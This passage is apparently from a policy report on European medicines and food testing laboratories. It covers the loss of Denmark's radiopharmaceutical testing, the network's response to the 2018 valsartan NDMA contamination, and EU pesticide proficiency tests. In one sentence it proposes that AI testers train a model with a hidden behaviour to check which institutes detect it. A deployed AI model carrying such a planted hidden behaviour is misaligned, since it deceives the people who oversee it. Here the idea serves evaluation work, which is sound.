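Over three years, 15% of these checks found an out-of-specification result, 46% found errors in the documentation, and 8% found errors that could affect the medicine's stability. The out-of-specification rate for jointly licensed medicines in 2023 was 3.4%. The products differed and were chosen in different ways, but these figures give no reason to think that the tests had become unnecessary.

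In August 2024 the laboratory learned that the Danish government would cut 1,000 full-time posts across its ministries in 2025. As part of the cuts, the analysis of radiopharmaceuticals would end on 1 January. The team of three chemists and two technicians spent much of its remaining time closing down its work.

鄧 and 侯 describe the laboratory as the last in the network still testing radiopharmaceuticals. The Danish report for 2024 supports this, describing it as the only one with the facilities and skills. The team had shared all its results through the network's database, whatever the product's licence type, so other countries lost this information too.

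The laboratory's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 show what changed:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 39 | 34 |
| Controls (target: 350) | 574 | 486 |
| Finished products called in (target: 150) | 201 | 229 |
| Products sent to other OMCLs | 11 | 6 |
| Fields listed for its audit attestation | biological, chemical, radiopharmaceutical | biological, chemical |

The number of employees fell by five, the size of the team, although other staff changes may have contributed. The laboratory still exceeded both its targets in 2025 and called in more products than the year before. The targets count both labelling checks on common tablets and tests that no other laboratory in Europe's network can do. A government that judges the laboratory by these numbers would hardly notice the closure.

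Denmark has kept some of its expertise in radiopharmaceuticals. It can still take part in inspections of the companies and hospitals that make them, and it can still check labels and documentation, where errors in documentation were its most common finding. However, it can no longer discover that a product with correct paperwork fails its specification. In 2025 a Danish Medicines Agency subcommittee was still reviewing draft pharmacopoeia texts on radiopharmaceuticals, but the laboratory no longer listed an expert in the pharmacopoeia's radiopharmaceutical group.

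The closure also came at a bad time, because the number of planned or ongoing trials of therapeutic radiopharmaceuticals counted by the EMA rose from three in 2018 to 80 by mid-2025. Most of these products are years from the market, if they reach it at all, and the agency expected only three applications for EU-wide radiopharmaceutical licences by 2027. One or two well-equipped laboratories could probably test the authorised products for all of Europe, so the field is well suited to specialisation.

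### The plan for missing capacity

In March 2025 the network issued an example action plan for incidents in which laboratories lack resources, to supplement an existing procedure for managing incidents. According to 鄧 and 侯, the plan covers shortages of staff, equipment, materials and reference standards, as well as tests that few or no OMCLs can do. It recommends a database of each laboratory's techniques and skills, with rules for keeping it up to date.

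Suppose hospitals in several countries report poor scans from the same type of kit. The network's Advisory Group would appoint a working group, which would list the affected products, companies and countries and ask the OMCLs what they could test. If the cause was unknown, the working group would draw up a plan for testing the ingredients and the finished kits. The plan also uses past incidents to show how to obtain samples and reference standards quickly.

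This would probably save time if a suitable laboratory existed but nobody knew about it. If no OMCL had the equipment to handle radioactive samples, the working group would soon find that out but would still have nowhere to send the kits.

The network planned to set up specialised centres to cover such gaps. It would first find out which laboratories had unusual equipment and skills, then weigh the advantages and risks of relying on them. The centres would also help the network prepare for new types of medicine. There is no known public announcement that any centre has opened, or that another OMCL has taken over radiopharmaceuticals.

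A single centre could not test all radioactive medicines, because some decay too quickly to be shipped. Fluorine-18, which hospitals use in many cancer scans, loses half its radioactivity about every 110 minutes. After an 11-hour journey, or six half-lives, less than 2% remains. A centre could receive kits and longer-lasting products by post, but the network would need laboratories near the production sites for the shortest-lived ones.

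Replacing the Danish team would also take time. Transferring the methods for even one ordinary vaccine usually takes at least a year, and the Danish laboratory had less than five months' notice. EDQM could ask any laboratory that is the only one in its field to give at least a year's notice before it stops, but it could not make a government comply, because the laboratories are national institutions.

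### How 11 laboratories took up gene therapy

The network spread knowledge of gene therapy among several laboratories from an early stage. Many gene therapies use adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small virus not known to cause disease, to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. The dose depends on how many copies of the gene the product contains, so a laboratory has to be able to count them.

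A laboratory can measure the dose of DNA in a sample with quantitative PCR, which copies DNA in repeated cycles until there is enough to detect. If every cycle doubles the DNA, a sample that becomes detectable three cycles before a standard contained eight times as much (2³). But if each cycle multiplies the DNA by only 1.9, the true ratio is 1.9³, or about 6.9, and a laboratory that assumed perfect doubling would overestimate the dose by about 17%. Laboratories therefore need to agree on the details of the procedure and show that it works before they compare results.

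The network's gene therapy working group had 11 OMCLs and held its 13th meeting in 2023. EDQM reports that a validation study of the counting method for products based on AAV2, one type of adeno-associated virus (AAV), came out that year. The group also finished a paper on the difficulties of testing gene therapies and continued to validate other standard methods for AAV products. A method for a whole class of products is especially useful to a small laboratory, which can learn it before knowing which company's product it will have to test.

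Laboratories need tests beyond counting DNA to show that the virus can enter cells and that the gene works once inside. These tests are likely to depend more on the particular product, so the group can share the general methods among all its members and leave some of the product-specific tests to one or two.

The batch release network is doing something similar for mRNA vaccines. It wrote separate guidelines for COVID-19 vaccines, RSV vaccines, and a combined COVID-19 and influenza vaccine. In Oslo, its members agreed to draft one guideline for all mRNA vaccines packed in fat particles, since these differ mainly in their RNA sequence.

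### Why one laboratory is too few

A team that does a difficult test every week will usually do it better than one that does it twice a year, and countries that send their samples to that team don't have to buy the equipment. This is a strong argument for having few laboratories in a field where tests are rarely needed, but it does not justify having only one.

Suppose a specialist laboratory has a 5% chance each year of permanently losing its funding. The chance that it does so within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With two laboratories whose risks are independent, the chance of losing both in that time is about 16%. A second laboratory helps less if both depend on the same government or if a recession hits both countries, so they should be in different countries and, ideally, have some joint European funding. Public AI testers would face the same risk if only one institute had the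 staff and security clearances to test models for knowledge about nuclear weapons.

A second laboratory can also keep work going when equipment fails. Italy's laboratory uses nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) to measure a chemical feature of a meningitis vaccine, and it tested 70 batches in 2023 and 2024 with consistent results. The instrument is expensive and needs experienced analysts, and a breakdown could delay the vaccine's release. However, another laboratory also releases this vaccine without using NMR.

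Having two laboratories also helps to explain disagreements with a manufacturer. 鄧 and 侯 describe a vaccine for which official results had long differed from the company's. The material was thick, and an investigation found that how analysts drew it into a pipette significantly affected the result. Two OMCLs and the manufacturer each used a different technique. With only one official laboratory, it would have been easier to assume that its analysts were making a mistake.

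Sharing also lets some countries benefit from work that others pay for. At least 19 of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area had no laboratory among the 11 that released vaccines in 2021, but all 30 could use the certificates. This may be fair, since a country may contribute in other ways and manufacturers' fees can cover part of the cost. But in the radiopharmaceutical case, the whole network depended on five Danish posts, and the Danish government had little reason to consider the benefit to other countries when deciding what to cut.

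A country that has a test done abroad for many years may also lose the people who understand it. Its authority then has trouble judging whether a surprising result is plausible, or whether the other laboratory has tested the right thing. Document reviews, inspections and occasional joint studies can preserve some of this knowledge at much lower cost than a full laboratory, but staff who have only read about a test will still find it harder to spot a mistake like the one with the pipettes.

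## The valsartan contamination of 2018

In June 2018, European authorities learned that valsartan, a common drug for high blood pressure and heart failure, contained N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA). NDMA causes cancer in animals, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency classes it as probably carcinogenic to humans. Some patients had been taking the contaminated drug every day for up to six years, and no official laboratory had noticed the NDMA. The OMCLs published three tests for NDMA within about 11 weeks of learning about the contamination.

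### How NDMA got into the drug

Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company, supplied valsartan to firms that sold the finished tablets in the EU. In 2012 it changed its manufacturing process. The valsartan molecule contains a tetrazole, a ring of four nitrogen atoms and one carbon atom, which chemists build using a highly reactive compound called an azide. Leftover azide can damage DNA, so Huahai destroyed it with sodium nitrite in acid. EMA's *Assessment report* (2019) explains how NDMA could form at this stage:

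1. The solvent, dimethylformamide, broke down at high temperature and released dimethylamine. It may also have contained some dimethylamine from the start.
2. The acid turned the sodium nitrite into nitrous acid.
3. The nitrous acid reacted with the dimethylamine to form NDMA.

A step that removed one hazard had therefore created another, NDMA. Batches contained from 0.1 to 240.1 parts per million (ppm) of it, probably because the amount formed depended on the exact reaction conditions.

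EDQM's *Update on detection of nitrosamines in valsartan and validated testing method* reports that valsartan made by Huahai's older process contained N-nitrosodiethylamine (NDEA), which is closely related to NDMA and a more potent carcinogen. Huahai told the authorities about NDEA more than two months after it found NDMA. The affected batches dated from 2011 to 2015, so the contamination began before Huahai changed its process.

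### From discovery to recall

Industry discovered the contamination. According to EMA's 2019 report, Huahai detected the NDMA. EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025), a review of the European response, says a manufacturer of a valsartan medicine reported it. Both accounts may be right, since one company could have found the NDMA and another reported it.

On 5 July 2018, the European Commission asked the EMA to review valsartan medicines. Mulero (2018), in *EU Recalls Some Valsartan Medicines Over Impurity*, reported the first EU recalls the next day. The authorities could recall products based on who made the valsartan in them, without waiting for an official test.

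Valsartan from a second Chinese company, Zhejiang Tianyu, soon turned out to contain NDMA too, at much lower levels. In September, the EMA extended its review to candesartan, irbesartan, losartan and olmesartan, related drugs ("sartans") with the same ring. Inspectors from Italy and EDQM visited Huahai's plant that month and found, among other faults, that the company had not investigated the contamination properly. On 28 September, the EU and the United States both banned the plant's valsartan, according to Pink Sheet's *The Reaction To Valsartan Impurities* (2019).

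EDQM meanwhile reviewed its certificates of suitability, which manufacturers use to show that the pharmacopoeia's tests can control the quality of their substance. By the end of January 2019 it had suspended 11 certificates, held by seven companies in China, India and Mexico. Not all of these companies had made Huahai's mistake. Bruguera (2019), presenting EDQM's findings, also blamed recycled solvents and production lines used for more than one process.

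### Why the tests missed it

Purity tests mainly target impurities that chemists expect. *Understanding the molecular–pharmaceutical basis of sartan recalls focusing on valsartan* names the three related substances that the European Pharmacopoeia listed for valsartan: its mirror image, a version with an extra chemical group, and a version with a slightly shorter side chain. NDMA is a much smaller molecule, so a test designed to separate valsartan from these close relatives might not detect it.

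Even if a chemist had seen a small unexplained signal, they might not have thought it important. One manufacturer applied a limit of 0.10%, or 1,000 ppm, to an impurity that had no specific limit. Huahai's worst batch contained 0.024% NDMA. That is far too much of a potent carcinogen, but a chemist would not have known that a stricter limit applied without identifying the substance.

There is no known public count of the valsartan samples the OMCLs tested between 2012 and 2018, but as with heparin, repeating the pharmacopoeia's tests would not have exposed the contaminant.

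Scientists already knew of the danger. The international guideline on DNA-damaging impurities singled out this class of substances, the nitrosamines, as unusually potent. Chemists also knew that nitrite and certain amines form nitrosamines in acid. The EMA's report cites a 1967 paper for one of the reactions that can produce NDEA.

Assessors had a chance to find the problem in the applications, because companies seeking certificates had sent EDQM information about their manufacturing processes. EDQM used this information after the discovery to identify risky processes, but before 2018 nobody appears to have asked what the nitrite might react with. Even a careful reader would have missed some of the contamination, because applications did not normally describe how a company recycled its solvents and authorities did not generally assess that risk.

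Huahai had the best chance of finding the NDMA because it knew the whole process and had samples of every batch. In a November 2018 warning letter, the FDA blamed the company for failing to detect the nitrosamines. Pink Sheet's *As Recalls Multiply, EU Agency Studies How To Rid Chinese Firm’s Valsartan* also mentions hints from an FDA inspection that the company could have caught the impurity earlier.

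### Three methods in 11 weeks

The OMCLs started work in early July and published their first methods on 21 September, according to EDQM's *OMCLs release three methods for determination of NDMA in sartans* (2018). EDQM did not give each laboratory's development time, but none of the three could have taken more than 11 weeks from start to publication.

- **Galway, Ireland.** The laboratory heats the sample in a closed vial and analyses the vapour by gas chromatography and mass spectrometry. This works because NDMA evaporates easily while the drug does not.
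- **Montpellier, France.** Liquid chromatography separates the NDMA, and a detector measures how much ultraviolet light it absorbs. Many laboratories have this equipment, but another substance that leaves the column at the same time can interfere.
- **Karlsruhe, Germany.** Liquid chromatography is followed by two stages of mass spectrometry. The instrument selects molecules of one mass, breaks them up and measures a fragment. For NDMA, *Recent Analytical Methods for N-Nitrosamine Analysis as Impurities in Drug Substances* lists a signal at 75 that gives a fragment at 58. Few other substances would match both numbers as well as the time in the column.

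Because the three methods used different techniques, they were unlikely to share the same weakness.

The Swiss OMCL and the Bavarian state laboratory, LGL, later published methods too, and the network extended its tests to NDEA. In April 2019, EDQM announced the first method for a third nitrosamine, NMBA, in losartan. EDQM warned that laboratories must validate some of these methods before using them on other products, because tablet ingredients can interfere with the measurement.

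EDQM coordinated the sampling. Bruguera describes risk-based testing plans and a common format in which laboratories reported their plans and results. EDQM also shared results with regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Taiwan under confidentiality agreements, and authorities used EDQM's information when deciding on recalls (EDQM, 2020).

The published methods were also useful to companies. The EMA asked companies to use one of the first three if possible, so that it could compare their results. OMCLs do not accept contract work from private companies, so they had to run the tests themselves or pay a commercial laboratory.

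### From parts per million to a daily tablet

The EMA based its limit for NDMA on experiments in rats, where a daily dose of 0.096 milligrams per kilogram of body weight caused tumours in half the animals. It assumed that risk falls in proportion to dose, so it divided that dose by 50,000 to reduce the risk from one in two to one in 100,000. For a person weighing 50 kilograms, the result is 96 nanograms a day, taken for a lifetime. The same calculation gives 26.5 nanograms a day for NDEA.

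Laboratories usually report the contamination in parts per million of the active substance. One part per million is one nanogram per milligram, so the conversion is simple:

**Nanograms per day = ppm in the active substance × milligrams of active substance per day**

The average NDMA level in the Huahai batches was 60.13 ppm, and the highest daily dose of valsartan is 320 milligrams. A patient on that dose would have taken 60.13 × 320 = 19,242 nanograms of NDMA a day, about 200 times the acceptable intake of 96 nanograms. At that dose, valsartan could contain at most 96 ÷ 320 = 0.3 ppm of NDMA without exceeding the acceptable intake.

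This assumes that all the NDMA in the active substance ends up in the tablet. OMCLs compared the two and found that tablets usually contained less NDMA, though results ranged from 51% less to 10% more.

Readers can also easily confuse parts per million of the active substance with parts per million of the tablet. *Rapid and efficient high-performance liquid chromatography analysis of N-nitrosodimethylamine impurity in valsartan* reports 54.7 ppm of NDMA in Huahai's valsartan but only 17.0 ppm in recalled Japanese tablets. The tablets weighed 250 milligrams and contained 80 milligrams of valsartan, so the weight of the other ingredients explains most of the difference. Each tablet contained 17.0 × 250 = 4,250 nanograms of NDMA, close to the 4,376 expected from 80 milligrams of valsartan at 54.7 ppm.

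A test is useful only if it can measure amounts below the limit. ProPharma Group's *Overview of published methods for nitrosamine impurities analysis in APIs* gives the quantitation limits (the lowest amounts a method can measure reliably) for one of the Bavarian laboratory's methods. They can be compared with the EMA's limits for each drug, all in ppm:

| | NDMA allowed | NDMA measurable from | NDEA allowed | NDEA measurable from |
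|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valsartan | 0.300 | 0.236 | 0.082 | 0.061 |
| Losartan | 0.640 | 0.492 | 0.177 | 0.149 |
| Irbesartan | 0.320 | 0.079 | 0.088 | 0.0195 |

The method was sensitive enough in every case, but only just for valsartan and losartan. The EMA initially wanted manufacturers to get below 0.03 ppm after a two-year transition period. This method could have checked that limit only for NDEA in irbesartan, but the EMA thought, based on data from the OMCLs, that more sensitive methods could reach it.

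### What the testing found

There is no known public total of the samples the OMCLs tested. Most of the published numbers come from the manufacturers. Huahai reported NDEA results to the EMA for 201 batches of valsartan, which contained 11.53 ppm on average. Hetero Labs, an Indian company, found NDEA in 25 of 535 batches of losartan. The highest level, 0.15 ppm, was just within the limit for losartan.

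The Swiss OMCL also measured too much NDEA in valsartan from another manufacturer, Mylan, and in the finished product. In other tests, OMCLs found NDEA close to the limit in losartan tablets, but neither NDMA nor NDEA in olmesartan samples.

These independent results were valuable because many companies had little data. Of the 34 licence holders that answered the EMA's questions about valsartan, only 11 provided NDMA measurements for their finished products. Some manufacturers stated that their process could not produce nitrosamines, usually without supporting test results. Negative results from companies were not always enough either. None of the candesartan results they sent to the EMA showed any NDMA or NDEA, but *The contamination of valsartan and other sartans, part 1* reports NDEA in one candesartan product.

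The EMA also estimated the cancer risk to patients. In its worst case, a patient took 24,100 nanograms of NDMA a day for six years, a total of about 21.5 times the acceptable lifetime amount. This suggests 21.5 extra cancers per 100,000 patients, or about one in 5,000. Adding four years of exposure to NDEA raises the risk to about one in 3,400.

These are cautious estimates, extrapolated from the effects of high doses in rats, and an early study of patients found no overall increase in cancer. The EMA warned patients not to stop taking their medicine without consulting a doctor, because untreated high blood pressure or heart failure was much more dangerous. The recalls caused critical shortages.

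### New rules and more affected medicines

The Commission made the outcome of the sartan review legally binding on 2 April 2019. Companies had two years to review their processes and make any necessary changes. According to EDQM's *N-nitrosamine contamination in brief*, the European Pharmacopoeia's revised monographs for the five sartans, which included temporary limits for nitrosamines, took effect on 1 January 2020. The laboratories had published their first methods more than 15 months before those limits applied.

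By then, regulators had found NDMA in other kinds of medicine. In September 2019 the EMA began reviewing ranitidine, which reduces stomach acid. Ranitidine itself seemed to break down into NDMA over time, so a batch could pass testing at the factory and become contaminated in storage. More NDMA might also form in the patient's body. The EU suspended all ranitidine medicines in 2020.

Companies also recalled batches of the diabetes drug metformin that year. The OMCLs could reuse some of their earlier work. In February 2020 the Swiss laboratory issued instructions for adapting its sartan test to metformin, and the laboratories in Bavaria and Karlsruhe published methods for both ranitidine and metformin.

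The biggest change for manufacturers came in September 2019, when the EMA and the national agencies launched a review of all medicines with chemically made active substances. Companies had to assess each product for the risk of nitrosamines, test those at risk, and fix any problem they confirmed. The authorities later added biological medicines to the review. They originally allowed three years for the chemical medicines but extended the deadline for the final step to October 2023, partly because companies struggled to develop sensitive enough tests.

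In November 2020, the EMA aligned the rules for sartans with those for other medicines. The limits now applied to the finished product and were based on the acceptable daily intake. The pharmacopoeia therefore removed the nitrosamine test section from the sartan monographs but kept a reworded warning about how manufacturers should control the risk.

European regulators also began a "lessons learned" exercise in May 2019, which produced a report in June 2020. EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in specific medicines* lists recommendations for better guidance on controlling impurities, on sampling and testing, and on the responsibilities of the companies involved in making a medicine, as well as for closer international cooperation and better communication with patients. By April 2025, regulators had dealt with most of these recommendations.

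Since then, the focus has moved to nitrosamines that form from the drug molecule itself. The EMA's 2025 review cites an estimate that about 40% of marketed products could be at risk. Most of these substances lack good data from animal studies, so in July 2023 regulators began setting limits according to chemical structure, from 18 nanograms a day for the most dangerous category to 1,500 for the least. By mid-2025 the EMA had published limits for more than 170 nitrosamines.

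Companies can temporarily use a higher limit while they correct a problem, normally for up to three years. In June 2025, the regulators' oversight group recommended deciding case by case whether some companies could have longer (EMA, 2025). The international guideline is under revision, with a target date of May 2028. As of 2026, companies must still reassess their products when new evidence appears and report any nitrosamines they find.

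### A good response to a problem others had found

The network did well once it knew what to look for. Eleven weeks is fast compared with the year or more that laboratories usually need to take over a vaccine manufacturer's methods. The network also helped companies and foreign regulators by publishing its methods. NDMA was easier to test for than most new contaminants, though, because chemists already knew its structure and had measured it in food and water. The laboratories had to adapt their techniques to tablets, but they did not have to identify the substance.

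The surge also depended on very few laboratories. All the sartan methods that EDQM lists from its network came from five of the roughly 70 OMCLs. For the newer nitrosamines that form from the drug itself, EDQM's *Nitrosamine testing activities of the OMCL Network* lists OMCL methods only from Bavaria and Switzerland. Other laboratories may be able to run these methods, and the network's 2025 plan for limited resources would help find them. But if the Bavarian and Swiss laboratories lost their specialists, the network would probably take much longer to respond to the next nitrosamine.

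Even with more specialists, the OMCLs could not have checked the whole market. They have published only a handful of methods for the newer nitrosamines, while regulators have set limits for well over a hundred substances. Companies had to do most of the testing, as they usually do, which is reasonable as long as regulators can make them test for the right substances.

The EMA's 2025 review calls the response a success because few products became unavailable and patients "have not been unduly exposed". That assessment fits the period after June 2018 better than the six years before it, when some patients took about 200 times the acceptable daily amount. The estimated cancer risk was small, though not because the control system had worked.

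The OMCLs are now more likely to detect known types of nitrosamine. Since 2023, EMA and EDQM have run a routine programme that tests centrally authorised medicines at risk of nitrosamine contamination and compares the results with what the companies reported. The programme could expose a company that had overlooked or understated a nitrosamine, but it is much less likely to find an unexpected contaminant from another chemical family, because the laboratories would again be testing for something else.

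To find that kind of problem first, assessors could ask a chemist with no connection to the company to list what else the ingredients might produce before they approve a change of process. A laboratory could then test for the most dangerous possibilities. In the valsartan case, this might have taken a few days in 2012. AI testers could do something similar if developers disclosed how they had trained a model, since a risky training method might suggest a test nobody had thought to run. The OMCLs could also screen a few ordinary medicines each year without a fixed list of targets, as they already do in exercises with unknown illegal products, although they would often find nothing.

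## European Union reference laboratories for food and feed

The medicines network relied on a few laboratories for its nitrosamine tests, whereas EU law on food and feed provides for a lead laboratory in each field and requires the others to take part in its trials. Regulation (EU) 2017/625 creates three tiers: European Union reference laboratories (EURLs), national reference laboratories (NRLs) and official laboratories.

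### Who appoints whom

The Commission sets up an EURL where official controls depend on laboratories using uniform and reliable methods. Under Articles 92 to 101 of the regulation, it must choose the laboratory through a public selection process. The appointment either has a fixed term of at least five years or is reviewed regularly. An EURL must be impartial, have access to the equipment it would need in an emergency, and hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for the methods it uses in this role. The Commission can inspect the laboratory and withdraw its appointment if it falls short.

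Each member state designates at least one NRL for every EURL. The NRL can be in another member state and can serve several countries, so a small country such as Malta does not need its own specialists in every field. The NRL passes on what it learns from the EURL, coordinates the country's official laboratories and, where necessary, trains their staff and runs proficiency tests for them. EURL-Salmonella reports that five EURLs for foodborne bacteria planned joint guidance on these tests, although each member state remains responsible for organising its own.

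National authorities designate the official laboratories. Under Title II of the regulation, they may designate only laboratories that are impartial and accredited, have enough trained staff and can deliver results on time. They must also audit the laboratories regularly, unless the accreditation assessments make the audits redundant. Ireland's food safety authority (FSAI) has service contracts with the agencies that provide the laboratories.

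The accreditation rule has some exceptions. Laboratories that only test meat for *Trichinella*, a parasitic worm, can work without accreditation under supervision. When an emergency requires a new method, a laboratory accredited for a similar method can use the new one for a year, and the authority can extend this period once.

### Which method comes first

An official laboratory cannot simply use the method it likes best. The regulation sets an order of preference:

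1. **EU rules, where they exist.** These may prescribe a method or only state how well a method must perform.
2. **International or EURL methods.** The laboratory can use a method that meets recognised international standards, or one that an EURL has developed or recommended and somebody has properly validated.
3. **National methods.** These follow national rules or, if there are none, come from the NRL. The laboratory can also use another method that one or more laboratories have validated.
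4. **Unvalidated methods.** If a test is urgent and none of the others exists, the NRL may use an unvalidated method until a validated one is ready.

The last step would be useful after a surprise like valsartan, because testing could begin before the validation study was finished.

To test grain for pesticides, most laboratories use a version of QuEChERS, short for "quick, easy, cheap, effective, rugged and safe". The analyst shakes milled grain with water and a solvent, adds salts to separate the two liquids, and analyses the solvent by chromatography and mass spectrometry. One run can detect many pesticides. The best-known version is a European standard, but even the laboratories that follow it do not all clean up the extract in the same way.

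They also need common rules for showing that their version works. The European Commission's *Analytical Quality Control and Method Validation Procedures for Pesticide Residues Analysis* provides these. Its coordinators include staff of the EURL for fruit and vegetables in Almería, Spain.

### A year at the cereals laboratory

The National Food Institute at the Technical University of Denmark is the EURL for pesticide residues in cereals and animal feed. Like other EURLs, it is responsible for giving NRLs guidance on methods, supplying them with reference materials, training their staff and advising the Commission. It also runs a yearly proficiency test, and *EUPT Proficiency Test EUPT-CF19, 2025* (Poulsen and Ninga, 2025) describes one that used rye.

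In 2024, Aarhus University grew the rye and sprayed it with 20 pesticides. Spraying a growing crop makes the test more realistic because pesticides can break down in the plant. For example, no pirimicarb remained at harvest, and all the prothioconazole had turned into another substance, which the laboratories had to find instead. The EURL then added ten substances to the harvested grain. Some had not been sprayed on the crop, and the others had left too little residue.

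On 28 October 2024, the EURL announced the test and published a list of 236 substances that the rye might contain, 174 of them compulsory. It mixed about 30 kilograms of grain and divided it into 100-gram bottles. Staff analysed two portions from each of ten bottles to check that the bottles were alike. They shipped the bottles on 27 January 2025 and kept testing stored samples until the deadline on 3 March to check whether the pesticides were breaking down.

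Participants had to use their routine methods and could not discuss the test with each other. The final report came out in December, and the next test, on oats, was due to start in February 2026.

The Commission owns the data and can see which laboratory got which result. Before it asks every country to monitor a new pesticide, it can check how many laboratories can measure it. Such information is one of the more useful kinds of advice an EURL can give.

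Other EURLs use proficiency tests to prepare for new concerns. JRC's *Report of the EURL FCM proficiency test FCM-25/01* describes one on PFAS, a group of very persistent industrial chemicals. The EURL for materials that touch food, such as packaging, asked laboratories to measure six PFAS in methanol. This is easier than extracting them from real packaging, so a laboratory that cannot do it is not ready to test packaging.

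### How the laboratories did

The rye test had 151 participants from the EU, Norway, Iceland and Switzerland, and all but one submitted results. The EURL calculated z-scores with the standard deviation set at 25% of the assigned value, and accepted results within two standard deviations. For the herbicide metribuzin, the assigned value was 0.040 milligrams per kilogram, so any result from 0.020 to 0.060 was acceptable. A laboratory that tested for a pesticide but missed it got a score of −4.

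Overall, 91% of the results were acceptable. The share was between 87% and 93% in each of the last seven tests, while the compulsory list grew from 160 substances to 174. But the average hides large differences between pesticides:

| Substance | Laboratories that tested for it (of 150) | Acceptable results | Missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metconazole | 130 | 97% | 0% |
| Azoxystrobin | 143 | 96% | 0% |
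| Cypermethrin | 138 | 90% | 4% |
| Mefentrifluconazole | 84 | 79% | 14% |
| Spirotetramat-enol | 98 | 77% | 12% |

Mefentrifluconazole, a fungicide, was new to the list. Only 67 of the 150 laboratories tested for it and got an acceptable result, compared with 137 for azoxystrobin. Public laboratories evidently need time to catch up with new products, even in a well-organised field with a legal duty to take part.

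To reach the top category, a laboratory had to test for at least 90% of the pesticides on the compulsory list, find at least 17 of the 19 compulsory pesticides in the rye, and report no pesticides that weren't there. Eighty-seven laboratories (58%) did so. Many of the rest measured accurately but tested for too few pesticides.

The NRLs did about as well as the other laboratories. Of the 35 participants marked as NRLs, 21 (60%) reached the top category. Missing it does not always mean poor work, because some NRLs cover only a few substances. But one NRL that missed it had tested for the whole compulsory list and got acceptable scores for only 4 of the 19 pesticides. A country's official laboratories therefore cannot assume that their NRL is better at this testing than they are.

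Some mistakes had little to do with chemistry. One laboratory found 18 of the 19 pesticides but got no acceptable scores, apparently because it reported its results in micrograms instead of milligrams. For pyraclostrobin, it reported 24, when the assigned value was 0.028 milligrams, or 28 micrograms.

Twenty-two laboratories reported pesticides that were not in the rye. Five of them reported lindane, probably because they confused it with a closely related substance that leaves the chromatography column at a different time.

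### A test with a known answer

The EURL also made a mistake by listing bifenazate and bifenazate-diazene separately in the proficiency test. It had added bifenazate-diazene to the sample, but 73 laboratories reported bifenazate, which was not there. Some used equipment that could not distinguish the two, and others used a method from another EURL that converts bifenazate-diazene into bifenazate. This does no harm in ordinary controls, because the legal definition of the residue covers both together. The organisers decided not to score either substance.

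Only 31 laboratories reported the substance that was in the sample, so a majority vote would have picked the wrong one. The EURL knew the correct answer because it had prepared the sample. Public AI testers could similarly train a model to have a hidden behaviour and then check which institutes find it.

The EURL uses the participants' results to determine how much of each substance is in the sample, with a calculation that limits the influence of extreme values. This gave 0.249 milligrams per kilogram for the herbicide aclonifen, while the EURL's own check of the bottles had averaged 0.314. A laboratory that reported the EURL's average would have had a z-score of about 1.0 and passed, but it could have failed if the allowed spread had been smaller.

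### When a national laboratory does badly

The EURL for mycotoxins (mould toxins such as the aflatoxins in pistachios) has published the steps it takes after a poor result. Its *Follow-up protocol* (Wageningen Food Safety Research, 2019) applies to any NRL that gets a questionable score, misses a toxin, reports a false positive, tests for only some of the toxins or cannot take part.

The EURL first asks the NRL what went wrong, and the NRL must reply within a month with the cause, a remedy, a timetable and a way to check that the remedy works. The exchange is confidential up to this point. If the reply is not good enough, the EURL can order a repeat test, offer training or visit the laboratory, and it then assesses the NRL again. After a visit, the EURL reports to the Commission.

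If the problems continue or the national reference laboratory does not cooperate, the EU reference laboratory sends the Commission the whole file. The Commission then tells the member state's authority to act. A laboratory that skips meetings can face the same procedure.

The NRL is responsible for following up poor results from official laboratories in its country. If an audit finds that a laboratory is underperforming in these tests and it does not fix the problem in time, the authority must withdraw the laboratory's designation, at least for the tasks concerned. The same rule applies to NRLs.

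These powers are formally strong, but outsiders cannot tell how often anyone uses them. The pesticide report identifies laboratories only by a code that changes with each test, so nobody outside the system can find out whether the NRL with four acceptable scores did better the following year. Some confidentiality is reasonable, since it encourages laboratories to admit mistakes, but the EURLs could still publish how many laboratories needed follow-up and how many of those passed the next time.

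### A second expert opinion

A food business can lose a whole shipment to a laboratory error, so Title II gives it the right to a second expert opinion at its own expense. This is mainly a right to have another qualified expert review the documents on the sampling and analysis. The business can also ask, at the time of sampling, for the authority to take enough material for a second analysis. The authority must do so where practical, and must tell the business if it cannot, for instance because there is too little of the product.

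Suppose an official laboratory reports lindane in an importer's grain. The importer's expert asks for the records and sees that the signal appeared at the wrong time, the same confusion that probably misled five laboratories in the rye test. If the authority does not accept this, the next step depends on national law. Member states may let the importer request a review of the original analysis and, where appropriate, a new analysis by another official laboratory.

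France allows this under Article R512-9-1 of its Consumer Code. In Ireland, FSAI guidance defines a dispute as one side disagreeing with the second expert's opinion, and the business has 10 working days to give the inspector written notice. The business pays for the extra work in both countries. The authority must still act promptly against any risk to health during a dispute, so the grain may spoil before the dispute is settled in the importer's favour.

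The right to a second opinion also applies to online sales. An inspector may order food from a website without saying who they are, but the authority must inform the seller once the sample has arrived.

Many borderline cases never get this far because authorities allow for measurement error before declaring a violation. Suppose the legal limit is 0.05 milligrams per kilogram and the uncertainty is 50%. If a sample measures 0.09, the true value could be as low as 0.045, so the authority would not treat it as a violation. If it measures 0.11, the lowest likely value is 0.055, which is still over the limit, so the authority would. Agriland's *EU food passes pesticide limits despite residues* describes one group of samples in which 2.4% exceeded the legal limit, but only 1.2% still did after this allowance.

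### Funding and the move from Britain

The EU helps EURLs with their costs, according to HaDEA's *EU Reference Laboratories for Animal and Plant Health, Food and Feed*. Pig World's *Food, feed and animal health labs get £25m backing from the EC* (2016) put the number of EURLs at 43 and their funding at almost £25 million, or roughly £580,000 each. Going by these decade-old figures, leading a field for the whole EU cost about as much as a small team of scientists and their equipment.

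Brexit required the EU to replace its reference laboratories in Britain, including those for avian influenza at Weybridge and foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright. Before Britain left in January 2020, the Commission assigned the avian influenza role to an Italian institute near Padua and the foot-and-mouth role jointly to the French agency ANSES and Belgium's Sciensano.

All three successors were already NRLs for the disease in question. The duty to have a national laboratory in each field is a strength of the system because it creates a pool of possible replacements. Conditions were also unusually favourable, since the Commission had more than three years between the referendum and Britain's departure, and both diseases are so dangerous to farming that many countries keep specialists anyway. By contrast, the Danish radiopharmaceutical team had no long notice period and no obvious successor.

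### A hierarchy and a network of equals

Both systems pool the work of national laboratories, but they divide authority differently:

| | Food and feed | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
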